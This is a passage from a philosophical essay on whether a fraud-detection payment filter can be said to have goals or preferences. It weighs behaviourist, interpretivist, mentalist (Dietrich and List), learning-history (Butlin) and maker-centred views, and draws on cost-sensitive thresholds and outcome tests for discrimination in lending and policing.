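To apply the measure to the payment filter, suppose that 90 of every 100 payments carry a 5% chance of fraud and the other 10 carry a 50% chance. The filter's scores match these risks, so it accepts the first group and declines the second.

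We can first define a utility function over the filter's own outputs, which assigns 1 to the decision that the rule makes for each payment and 0 to the alternative. The filter always makes the better decision by this standard, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69. But a rule that accepts payments with even order numbers and declines the rest would also get the maximum if we defined its utility function in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the observer allows flexible enough utility functions. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would therefore not tell us much. To avoid this problem, they leave out the system's actions and use only variables such as the state of its environment.

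A utility function over fraud losses assigns −1 to each accepted fraud and 0 to everything else. Out of 100 payments, the filter lets through 4.5 frauds on average. Tossing a coin for each payment would accept half of each group on average and let through 4.75 frauds. By this standard the filter is hardly better than the coin, and its score is 0.00 to two decimal places. Declining every payment would avoid all fraud, but the filter accepts most payments.

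If 99 of every 100 payments instead belong to the safer group, the filter lets through 4.95 frauds and the coin only about 2.7. The score rises to 0.37, but β is now negative, so the model that best predicts the filter is an agent that seeks out fraud. MacDermott and colleagues point out their measure scores a policy that minimises a utility function as highly as one that maximises it. They suggest one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, which would give the filter −0.37.

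A more sensible utility function also counts sales, with 1 for a good sale, −4 for an accepted fraud and 0 for a declined payment. Accepting a payment is then worth 0.75 on average in the safer group and −1.5 in the riskier one. The filter's decisions are the best possible, and the score is again 0.69. This time the score is informative, because a rule based on even order numbers would get zero if order numbers have nothing to do with fraud. But it doesn't identify the cost ratio, because with only these two groups of payments, any ratio between 1 and 19 gives the same score. Narrowing the ratio down to 4 would require payments at many levels of risk.

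MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero on any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. Declining a payment doesn't change whether its sender is honest. So if "the filter prefers low-risk payments" is a claim about which payments arrive, the filter has no such goal by this measure.

### Goals that fit too easily

The problem with scoring a system on its own actions is quite general. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and believed environment. They construct an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. They present this as a challenge to attempts to recognise agents from their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. The companion paper, *Formalising the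 intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone could distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

The theorem shows that such a goal always exists, but not that attributing it is worthwhile. To state the goal for a payment filter, we would have to write out the whole acceptance rule and add that any departure from it leads to disaster. This description is longer than the rule and predicts nothing more, so it would rank below the rule if we favored shorter descriptions. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would ever be fruitful, and they acknowledge that their framework does not yet rank attributions from better to worse. The predictive view requires such a ranking, and simplicity is the obvious candidate for the criterion.

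Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that simplicity cannot do this work for small systems. If a system makes one binary decision, its policy already has a very short description, and no goal could shorten it further. They add that a comparison based only on actual behaviour can mistake an accident for an aim. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to do so. (They propose instead to ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.)

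How strongly the first objection applies to the filter depends on how many features the filter uses. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether the countries match, two bits can specify any of the four possible rules: accept everything, decline everything, accept only matches, or accept only mismatches. With ten such features, there are 1,024 kinds of payment and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, so a short description could in principle save many bits. But most of the saving would come from a compact formula for the score, not from the cost ratio.

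Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a deeper problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. Because people are not fully rational, an observer has to infer both a reward function, which plays the part of a utility function, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot separate them, since for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. They argue that choosing the simplest pair is not enough to find the right one.

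Three trivial pairs of a planner and a reward function reproduce any policy. For the payment filter, the first has a planner that ignores its reward function and runs the acceptance rule, with a reward of zero for everything. The second has a planner that maximises reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the rule does. The third has a planner that minimises reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the rule does. Any pair that reproduces the rule contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the rule. Each trivial pair adds only a few instructions to the rule, so all three are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person's biases and values would be considerably more complex.

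The sign of the utility function is just as hard to determine. If a planner and a reward function reproduce some behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and get the same behaviour from a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, with a description that is hardly any longer. A filter that maximises profit at a cost ratio of 4 therefore makes the same decisions as one that minimises the negative of that profit. More data would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational or which goals are likely, and that no observation can supply them.

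If a utility function is only a tool for predicting the filter, this objection is weak, because both versions predict equally well. Dennett's strategy also gives a way to choose between them. It starts by assuming perfect rationality, which rules out a perfect minimiser, and weakens that assumption only where necessary. It then attributes the desires that the system ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. There is no such list for a payment filter, so an observer has to find out what its owners use it for.

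Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, accepts that preferences depend on the interpreter in this way. He says that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. He also distinguishes using such an interpretation to predict what a system will do from using it to find out what the system prefers, so that somebody can satisfy those preferences. The best interpretation for one purpose need not be the best for the other. A merchant can forecast how many payments the filter will decline next week with either sign on profit in the utility function. But the merchant has to know whether profit is good or bad to decide whether the filter is doing its job, and the filter's decisions do not contain that information.

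## The view that preferences are inner states a classifier lacks

Mentalists think that a preference is a state of the chooser that helps to cause the choice, so when the payment filter's decisions don't settle a question, they can look for evidence inside the system. Dietrich and List, who defend this view for economics, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some. They hold that "wants" and "believes" describe something real about Franz, just as "electron" describes something real in physics. On this view, whether the filter has preferences depends on whether it contains any such state.

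### Four mistakes about evidence

Dietrich and List argue that Gul and Pesendorfer's case for a "mindless" economics rests on four mistakes. The first is deciding in advance what counts as evidence. Physicists treated the Higgs boson as purely theoretical until they had instruments that could detect it, and economists could similarly add verbal reports or brain scans to their records of choices. AI researchers already combine kinds of evidence in this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a grid-navigating language model's behaviour with an optimal policy and also analyse its internal representations. The owner of a payment filter can easily get evidence beyond its behaviour by reading the code.

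Gul and Pesendorfer also confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, a theory that economists test only against choices can still be about what produces those choices. So two different theories can imply the same choices, and one of them can be false. For example, the filter that squares its scores makes the same decisions as the original, but it is a different program, and a claim about which one the shop is running is either true or false.

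A third mistake is to infer that something does not exist because nobody can observe it. Physicists see only the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, but the best theory of those trails needs electrons. Occam's razor, the principle that a theory should not posit more than it needs, therefore gives no reason to reject electrons.

The last mistake, which Dietrich and List call the maximization dogma, is to insist that every theory of behaviour should describe the maximisation of some function. They regard whether behaviour fits that description as an empirical matter. Herbert Simon, for instance, proposed that people often satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. The filter's code resembles Simon's rule more than maximisation, since it checks one score against one standard and never compares the value of accepting with that of declining.

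Economists use "revealed preference" for two different claims. The first is that economists may use only choices as evidence of what people prefer. The second is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. The second claim conflicts with mentalism, but a mentalist can accept the first, perhaps as a way of marking economics off from psychology. Dietrich and List, who dispute both claims, note that the word "revealed" even suggests that behaviour is a sign of something else.

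Dietrich and List argue from the scientific practice of provisionally accepting that whatever our best theories require is real. The best theories of economic decisions require preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that these are real unless they doubt the theories. A critic might object that a utility function could correspond to something real that isn't mental. Dietrich and List reply that a state is mental at least partly because of its role. Beliefs represent the world to an agent and preferences motivate the agent's actions, so anything that plays either role is a good candidate for a mental state.

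The dispute matters in practice when several explanations fit the same choices. In Amartya Sen's example, a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and the small one when the large apple is gone. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company. All three explanations fit the choices at dinner, but they may predict different answers if the guest is asked, and different choices in situations not yet observed. Dietrich and List conclude that one of them can be correct even when the choices don't show which.

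### A threshold in memory

This argument gives the filter preferences only if the best theory of the filter includes them. Dietrich and List warn against explaining things at the wrong level. They explain a cat's arrival in the kitchen by its desire to eat and its belief that there is food there, rather than by its neurons. This explanation is easy to adjust if the cat smells food in the living room and goes there instead. If Windows crashed after a software installation, they would look for programming errors before tracing electrons through the chips. The filter seems closer to Windows, because its weights, score and threshold explain each decision without any mention of preferences.

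But if roles are what count, one of those parts might play the role of a preference. The score is something like a belief, since it represents how likely fraud is. The threshold is the best candidate for a preference, since the program stores it separately from the score and it helps cause every decision. If an engineer lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, the filter behaves like a shopkeeper who has become more afraid of fraud, although its estimates of the risk have not changed.

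The threshold does only part of what a preference does, however. According to *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the basic idea behind belief and desire is that a thinking system "does what it thinks will bring about what it wants". The filter estimates what a payment is like, but it does not represent what will follow from accepting the payment, and its threshold does not refer to sales or losses. If the customer's bank takes over liability for fraud, a shopkeeper who dislikes losses can respond by changing only a belief, whereas the filter needs a new threshold.

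A different program would come closer to having a preference. Suppose it stores the cost of an accepted fraud as 4 and the cost of a lost sale as 1, and one of its inputs shows who bears the loss from fraud. For each payment, it calculates the expected cost of accepting and of declining, and picks the decision with the lower cost. At a score of 0.15, accepting costs 0.6 and declining costs 0.85, so it accepts. At 0.3, the costs are 1.2 and 0.7, so it declines. Its decisions on ordinary payments match those of the original filter, so nobody could tell the two apart from a log of those payments. But when the bank bears the loss, the new program accepts at 0.4 without any change to the stored costs. A mentalist could therefore hold that this program has a state that works like a preference and that the original has none.

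Two stored numbers and a multiplication may still seem too little to count as a preference. *The Road to Wanting* notes that a thermostat does not predict the consequences of its actions, search for an action that leads to a preferred result, or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater. The expected-cost program does predict and compare, in a rudimentary way. But it doesn't learn, and it would go on using the same costs and formula however badly its decisions turned out.

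### Functions and goals

Learning is central to the account in Butlin (2022), *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Butlin compares classifiers with systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts repeatedly in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more total reward. Researchers routinely call such programs agents, whereas spam filters and image classifiers do not seem to be agents. Butlin argues that this reflects a real difference between the two kinds of system.

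He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom an action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's theory, an output is an action if it comes about in a way that meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that kind of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with the feature.

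A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Red pellets put its visual system into a certain state, and because pecking in that state brings palatable food, the state comes to cause pecking. Dretske would say that the bird now acts on a belief that there are red pellets in front of it.

Butlin considers it a problem that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets the conditions. Its engineers trained it with supervised learning, the same method used for the payment filter. They gave the network an image, compared its output with the correct label, adjusted the weights to make that label more probable, and repeated this with many more images. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and it causes the output "panda" because of that correlation. The payment filter also meets the conditions if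 we count its score as its output. A mismatch of countries raises the score because mismatches correlated with fraud in the past payments.

Butlin thinks it is a mistake to call AlexNet an agent. Its function is to classify images, which it can do well or badly, but a heart can also perform its function well or badly. He borrows from the philosophy of biology the idea that functions come from history. If hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, then pumping blood is their function. Training gives functions to a network's weights in a similar way, since it keeps the combinations that have good effects and modifies the others. But a goal belongs to a whole system and requires a more specific history.

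AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what that output makes possible later. Its training couldn't have taught it this, because the feedback specified the correct output for the image just shown, and the network's output had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what it just did. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It receives the pixels on the screen and the changes in the game score, but nobody tells it which move was correct.

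DQN uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

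Suppose one opening move earns 1 point and leads nowhere, while another earns nothing but leads to a situation where a further move earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment corrects half the error. When the system first earns the 10 points, its estimate for the further move rises to 5. The next time it makes the unrewarded opening move, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for that move rises to 2.25. The estimate for the 1-point move never exceeds 1, so the system comes to favour the unrewarded move because of where it leads. The payment filter's error, by contrast, is the gap between its score for a payment and what that payment turned out to be, and the next payment doesn't affect it.

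Butlin's definition of an agent combines learning with this sensitivity to later effects. An agent produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a process that includes learning, is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Only systems with this history have goals in Butlin's sense, though he does not mean that they have a goal in mind as a person might. Freezing a system after training doesn't change whether it has goals, because its outputs still result from the same process. The payment filter would therefore lack goals even if it kept learning in the same way.

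### Filters whose decisions have consequences

AlexNet is an easy case because labelling one picture does not affect the next, but a payment filter's decisions often have later effects. A thief who gets one stolen card accepted may come back with twenty more, and an honest customer may leave after the filter declines an order. Butlin's argument still applies. He says that even if AlexNet's outputs did affect its later inputs, its training method would take no account of sequences, so the network could not learn to exploit the effect. He makes the same point about language models trained only to predict the next word. In use, each word they produce becomes part of their next input, but this did not happen during training. The filter likewise learned from a table of past payments with known outcomes, and the same table would have produced the same weights whether or not thieves come back.

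Training the filter by reinforcement learning would not necessarily make it an agent either. Suppose its engineers set a reward of 1 for a good sale, −4 for an accepted fraud and 0 for a declined payment, and every payment comes from a new customer who never returns. The filter would learn to accept payments with a fraud probability below 0.2. This resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, because their actions don't affect the situation they face next.

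The result is different if the rewards cover a customer's whole history with the shop. Take a first order with a fraud probability of 0.25. Accepting it loses money on average, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. But suppose an honest customer will place two more orders if the first is accepted and will never return if it is rejected. Without discounting, the later orders add 0.75 × 2, or 1.5, so accepting the first is worth 1.25 in total. A filter that used Q-learning on such histories could learn to accept the first order for the sake of the later ones, and on Butlin's account it would be an agent. Its goal would be more reward from each customer, so "the filter prefers low-risk payments" would still be a poor description of it.

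Suppose another company records this filter's decisions and trains a classifier to copy them by supervised learning. The copy makes the same decisions, so a behaviourist would attribute the same preferences to both. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. The value of repeat custom explains why the copy's training data look as they do, but the process that trained it was not sensitive to that value.

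This verdict also separates Butlin from Dietrich and List. If the copying happened to produce exactly the same weights, no present inner state would distinguish the agent from the mimic. Butlin considers defining action by its immediate causes instead, such as reasoning at the moment of choice. He objects that this would make it hard to tell AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output. He also accepts that, on his view, a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to look for preferences in what a system now does or contains.

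Some accounts put more weight on what the system contains. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead through a model of their environment can also do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as the essential property of any agent. The original filter, with its stored threshold, has no model of outcomes. The expected-cost program arguably has a very small one, although its engineers wrote it by hand.

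### Learning or design

Whether it matters that engineers wrote the model is an old question. Butlin reports that Dennett, criticising Dretske in 1991, asked why learning has to establish the connection between environment, inner state and behaviour, when evolution or design could do so. An engineer could work out the value of repeat custom on paper and write a filter that accepts first orders up to a fraud probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. That filter could make the same decisions as one that had learned to make them.

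Butlin mentions the simple reply that, without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He finds this unsatisfying because it shows that the requirement gives the expected answers, but not why learning matters. He gets further by appealing to autonomy, which a standard AI textbook defines as the degree to which a system does not depend on its designers' knowledge. The hand-written filter contains only the engineer's own conclusion about repeat custom. Butlin likewise sees little autonomy in programs that merely find the best plan in a model that a programmer supplied. He admits that a full justification would need more, and he grants Dretske the point for the rest of his argument.

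The ordinary payment filter has some autonomy in this sense, since nobody at the shop had to know in advance how much a mismatch of countries matters. Autonomy can therefore explain how the filter differs from a thermostat, but it does not make the filter an agent. The filter would not be an agent even if the learning requirement were dropped, because wherever its weights came from, it estimates only the risk of the present payment and not what accepting it makes possible later.

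### Supervised learning inside game-playing systems

Recent work on human learning raises a harder problem for Butlin, because it blurs the contrast between the two kinds of training. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that supervised learning underlies most of the successes of modern AI, including programs that play games. It needs only a target to compare each output with, and people don't have to supply the targets as they do when they label photographs. For a language model, the target is the next word of an existing text. For an image generator, engineers add known noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. Supervised learning can also be used for chess, even though the only feedback is a win or a loss after a long series of moves. Methods of the same family as Q-learning train a network to predict how promising a position is. The targets come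 from later experience, either the final result or the network's own later estimates, and good predictions can then guide the choice of moves.

In the Q-learning formula, R + γQ(s′, a′) is the target and Q(s, a) is the output. Training a network such as DQN can then reduce the error by adjusting the weights in small steps, much as training the payment filter does. If Rothschild is right, Butlin cannot use the way the weights change to distinguish a function from a goal.

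Butlin can locate the difference between DQN and the payment filter in their training targets. He compares the Q-function to the function that a supervised learner tries to approximate, but points out that DQN never receives the true value of the action it took. It constructs a target from the reward and the situation its action led to, so the action's effects influence what it learns. The payment filter's target is whether a past payment was fraudulent, which the filter's decision doesn't change. Rothschild's qualifications also help Butlin. He acknowledges that one can trivially recast almost any learning problem as a supervised one, and bases his argument on the recastings that work in practice. He also describes supervised learning as one component of larger systems that are not themselves instances of it. Butlin could say that the goal belongs to the larger system.

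It is not always clear where that larger system ends, because people can construct such targets by hand. Suppose the shop's analysts label each past order, including some that the filter declined, with the profit the customer brought in over the following year. They train a network to predict this profit for each decision, install a filter that picks the decision with the higher prediction, and repeat the process every year. Each round of training is ordinary supervised learning, but the whole cycle closely resembles Monte Carlo control, a form of reinforcement learning. A system using Monte Carlo control follows one policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each action in each situation, switches to the actions with higher averages, and starts again. Butlin counts this kind of learning as sufficient for agency, even though the system need not represent which situations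 its actions lead to.

By that standard, something at the shop has a goal. But the analysts decided to count a year's profit, and they compile the labels and install each new version, so they are part of the learning process. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. If they are right, there may be no single answer to whether the goal belongs to the filter alone or to the filter and the analysts together.

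## The view that the preferences belong to the makers

On the fourth view, the only preferences involved are those of people like the analysts in that example, who want the shop to make money. A height bar at the entrance to a fairground ride keeps small children off, but the concern for safety belongs to the people who put it there. The same is true of the payment filter, although it is more complicated. On this view, "The filter prefers low-risk payments" is shorthand for a claim about what its owner prefers, and the filter's threshold is evidence for that claim.

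### What a threshold implies

Write a for the cost of declining a good payment and b for the cost of accepting a fraudulent one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. At a fraud probability of p, accepting costs pb on average and declining costs (1 − p)a, so accepting is cheaper when

p < a/(a + b)

A threshold of 0.2 implies that missing a fraud costs four times as much as blocking a good sale (b/a = 4). On this view, the ratio describes the preferences of the owner, who would give up as many as four good sales to avoid one fraud. This inference assumes that the score is a true probability and that somebody chose the threshold with these costs in mind.

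The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing matters less. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives each of the four outcomes its own cost. The formula still holds if a is how much worse it is to decline a good payment than to accept it, and b is how much worse it is to accept a fraud than to decline it. Elkan points out that the four costs affect the decisions only through a single number, so nobody can tell from the threshold whether a fraud costs the shop £4 or £4,000.

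A classifier's decisions can't show whether its owner's figures for gains and losses make sense. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Four customers who repay their loans leave the bank 4 better off. One customer who repays, one who defaults, one good customer refused and one bad customer refused leave it 4 worse off. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6. A corrected table would count 1 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for any refusal. Under both tables, the bank should lend when the chance of default is below 1/6, so no one could detect the mistake from its decisions.

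The cost ratio also combines the owner's attitudes with their circumstances. Suppose profit is 20% of the price of every order. Declining a good £100 order loses £20, and accepting a fraudulent one loses £80 worth of goods, so the ratio is 4. If we ignore fees and repeat custom, the best threshold equals the profit margin. A shop with a 5% margin should use 0.05, which implies a ratio of 19, even if its owner has the same goal of making more money and is no more afraid of fraud.

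A fixed threshold fits these shops because both costs grow in proportion to the order, but in many other cases they don't. In Elkan's example of card transactions, approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further crime. The best threshold is then about 0.23 for a $50 transaction and 0.04 for a $1,000 one. A threshold of 0.2 would be right only for transactions of about $65. scikit-learn's manual has a similar fraud detection example, in which the cost of an error depends on the amount. An owner who used 0.2 for every transaction might have unusual costs, or might never have thought about the amount.

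The score may not be a true probability either. Elkan warns that naive Bayes classifiers, like the simple filter described at the start, tend to produce scores that are too extreme. That filter gave a score of 0.23 to a payment with an unfamiliar device and mismatched countries. But honest customers who are travelling often trigger both signals. If the two together multiply the odds of fraud by 12 rather than 30, the true probability is 0.11, and the filter declines a payment that its owner might have wanted to accept. Elkan advises engineers to find the best threshold for such a model by testing it on data. If they settled on a score of 0.2, and one in ten payments with that score were fraudulent, the implied cost ratio would be 9.

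### Why the data cannot choose the threshold

Philosophers of science have a general argument that choices like this one require values. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, traces it to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk. A shop takes this risk with every payment it accepts, and its owner can't work out how much risk to take from past payments, however many there are.

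Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need the same estimate of the chance that the vaccine contains live virus, but they may reasonably decide differently because the consequences of an error differ. The payment filter comes close to this division of labour. Engineers supply the score and the merchant sets the threshold, so on Jeffrey's view only the threshold would express anyone's values.

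Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that inductive risk also enters earlier, when scientists choose their methods and interpret their data. Karaca applies a similar argument to binary classifiers, using the example of a bank that has to balance financial risk-taking against security. If engineers write the bank's costs into the loss function, the same past loans will produce different weights for a bold bank than for a cautious one. The bank's values then affect the model itself, so separating the score from the threshold no longer isolates them.

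Elkan describes another way to build in the costs. Suppose an engineer randomly discards three quarters of the good payments from the training data. This multiplies the odds of fraud in the data by four, so a payment with a true fraud probability of 0.2 should now score 0.5. A standard program that declines at 0.5 would make the same decisions as the original filter. Someone who found 0.5 in the code and applied the formula would wrongly conclude that the owner considered the two errors equally bad. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, which lets others find the owner's valuation.

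Karaca says that measuring how well a model's predictions match the test data is a factual matter, and that values enter when the model's users judge whether the match is good enough. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some arguments of this type "too quick", because the design of learning algorithms also has justifications that concern only finding the truth. He still accepts that applying those justifications involves other value judgements.

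This argument only partly supports the makers' view. It shows that justifying a threshold requires somebody's values, but a shop can run a filter whose threshold nobody has justified.

### Inferring values from an allocation

When the makers have not said what they value, an observer can try to work it out from what their rule does. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method for programmes that rank people for a benefit. A programme might put a household near the top because the household would gain a lot, or because officials care about it more than about others. With a single kind of gain, their model of the value of helping household i is

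ΔSᵢ = μᵢ(Δvᵢ + C)

where Δvᵢ is how much the household gains, μᵢ is the weight that the programme gives it, and C is the value of providing the benefit regardless of its effects. An experiment provides estimates of the gains. The method then finds the weights that best reproduce the ranking.

They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month on average if they met conditions such as sending their children to school and taking them to the doctor. Administrators had randomly chosen which villages would start early, so researchers could estimate how much different households gained. The programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households 47% higher than others with similar characteristics. But indigenous households gained much more from the programme, and would have ranked higher still if every household had counted equally. The ranking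 was consistent with giving them a weight 11.7% lower than other households.

Mexican officials had classified households by income and then approximated that classification with a formula based on household characteristics. They were ranking households by poverty, without estimates of how much each would gain, so it would be rash to conclude that they cared less about indigenous families. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences can differ from the policymakers' own if the policymakers were wrong about the programme's effects. They suggest that officials who saw the results could change the policy to match what they valued. The 11.7% is therefore best read as the weight officials would have needed to choose this ranking if they had known the programme's effects.

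The analyst's choice of variables also affects which preferences officials appear to have. If officials were biased against a racial group and the analyst left race out of the model, the bias could look like a preference about income.

### Prejudice and borderline cases

Economists who study discrimination have tried to infer a more specific preference, a lender's dislike of a group. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, criticised studies that compared how often banks approved minority and white applicants with similar finances. He argued that researchers should compare profits instead, a method known as the outcome test. A prejudiced bank turns away minority applicants who would be slightly profitable but accepts white applicants who are no better, so its loans to minorities should earn more. Similarly, if a shop's owner disliked foreign customers and declined their payments at 0.1 rather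 than 0.2, we would expect less fraud among the foreign payments the shop accepted.

Becker's reasoning is about borderline applicants, but averages are the easiest figures to obtain. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how averages can mislead with an example about police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. They apply the same threshold to everyone, but the difference in these rates makes it look as though they search black drivers on weaker suspicion.

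Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations with the same search and success rates. In both, officers search 71% of the red group and 64% of the blue group, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. In the first situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so they are harder on the red group. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they are harder on the blue group. The situations also differ in how suspicion is spread within each group, which the rates don't show.

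Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a partial solution that combines the approval rate with the outcome. Suppose lenders approve a group less often and its borrowers repay more often. The group must then face a stricter threshold, provided its share of applicants either keeps rising or keeps falling as the probability of repayment rises. They found that this condition was approximately true in data on lending, law school students, criminal defendants and police stops.

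Other researchers look at borderline cases directly. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that borderline minority borrowers default 6.9% of the time and other borderline borrowers 6.3%, a difference too small to indicate prejudice. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British lender that assigned new applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. Some examiners were more lenient than others, which let the researchers estimate how much borderline applicants earned the lender. Borderline immigrants earned it £570 more in the long run than borderline applicants born in Britain. By Becker's test, the examiners were biased against immigrants.

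But the lender judged its examiners by whether borrowers defaulted in the short run, and by that measure the bias disappeared. The examiners seem to have applied the same standard to everyone, but it was the wrong standard for the firm's long-run profits. This is a problem for the makers' view, because the examiners were responding to incentives the firm had designed, and their decisions still matched the firm's own goal poorly. Attributing the pattern to "the lender's preferences" would have misdescribed what the lender wanted.

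### One rule, many beliefs and costs

In that case people made the decisions, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 loans that a US platform had approved and priced automatically. Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and those to women 9.1%. If taste explains these differences, the platform appears to have favoured black borrowers and men.

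The platform's targets contradict this. It aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its average targets for black borrowers and for men were among the highest. Coots and colleagues traced the gaps at least partly to errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its scores, so they trained a substitute model on the same features, without race or gender. Their model underestimated how often black borrowers would default and overestimated it for women. The apparent preference for some borrowers was therefore probably a mistaken belief about their risk of default.

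As the example of the squared scores showed, decisions alone cannot separate the two. For a payment exactly on the borderline,

(b/a) × p/(1 − p) = 1

where p is the probability of fraud that the decision-maker assigns to it. The decisions therefore determine only the product of the cost ratio and the odds.

Suppose an auditor finds that a tenth of the shop's borderline payments from new customers are fraudulent, compared with a fifth of those from existing customers. The owner might consider a fraud nine times as bad as a lost sale when the customer is new, perhaps because new customers bring in less business. Or the owner might consider a fraud four times as bad as a lost sale for every customer, but use a model that estimates twice the true risk for new customers' borderline payments. Either explanation fits the audit. Dobbie and colleagues make the same point about loan examiners, since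 prejudice and inaccurate stereotypes lead to the same outcomes for borderline applicants.

The makers' view has a practical advantage here, because the auditor can ask the owner. The auditor can also check the scores. If the model gave both groups' borderline payments a score of 0.2, and the owner had approved a single threshold, the second explanation would be much more likely. The decisions would then result from the owner's preference combined with the model's mistaken belief.

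### When nobody chose the number

Sometimes the makers have not made a valuation. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. This makes a and b equal in the formula. Some writers regard even this as a value judgement. According to *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), any objective that maximises an unweighted average, such as accuracy, is in effect a statement about how to distribute value.

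The phrase "in effect" is accurate, but it doesn't establish that anyone holds the view. A shop might install the simple two-feature filter and leave the threshold at 0.5. No payment can score above 0.23, so the filter accepts everything. It is still 99% accurate, since only one payment in a hundred is fraudulent. If someone asked the owner whether a fraud was no worse than a lost sale, the owner would probably say no and change the setting. We can hold the owner responsible for the losses without attributing to them a preference they would reject.

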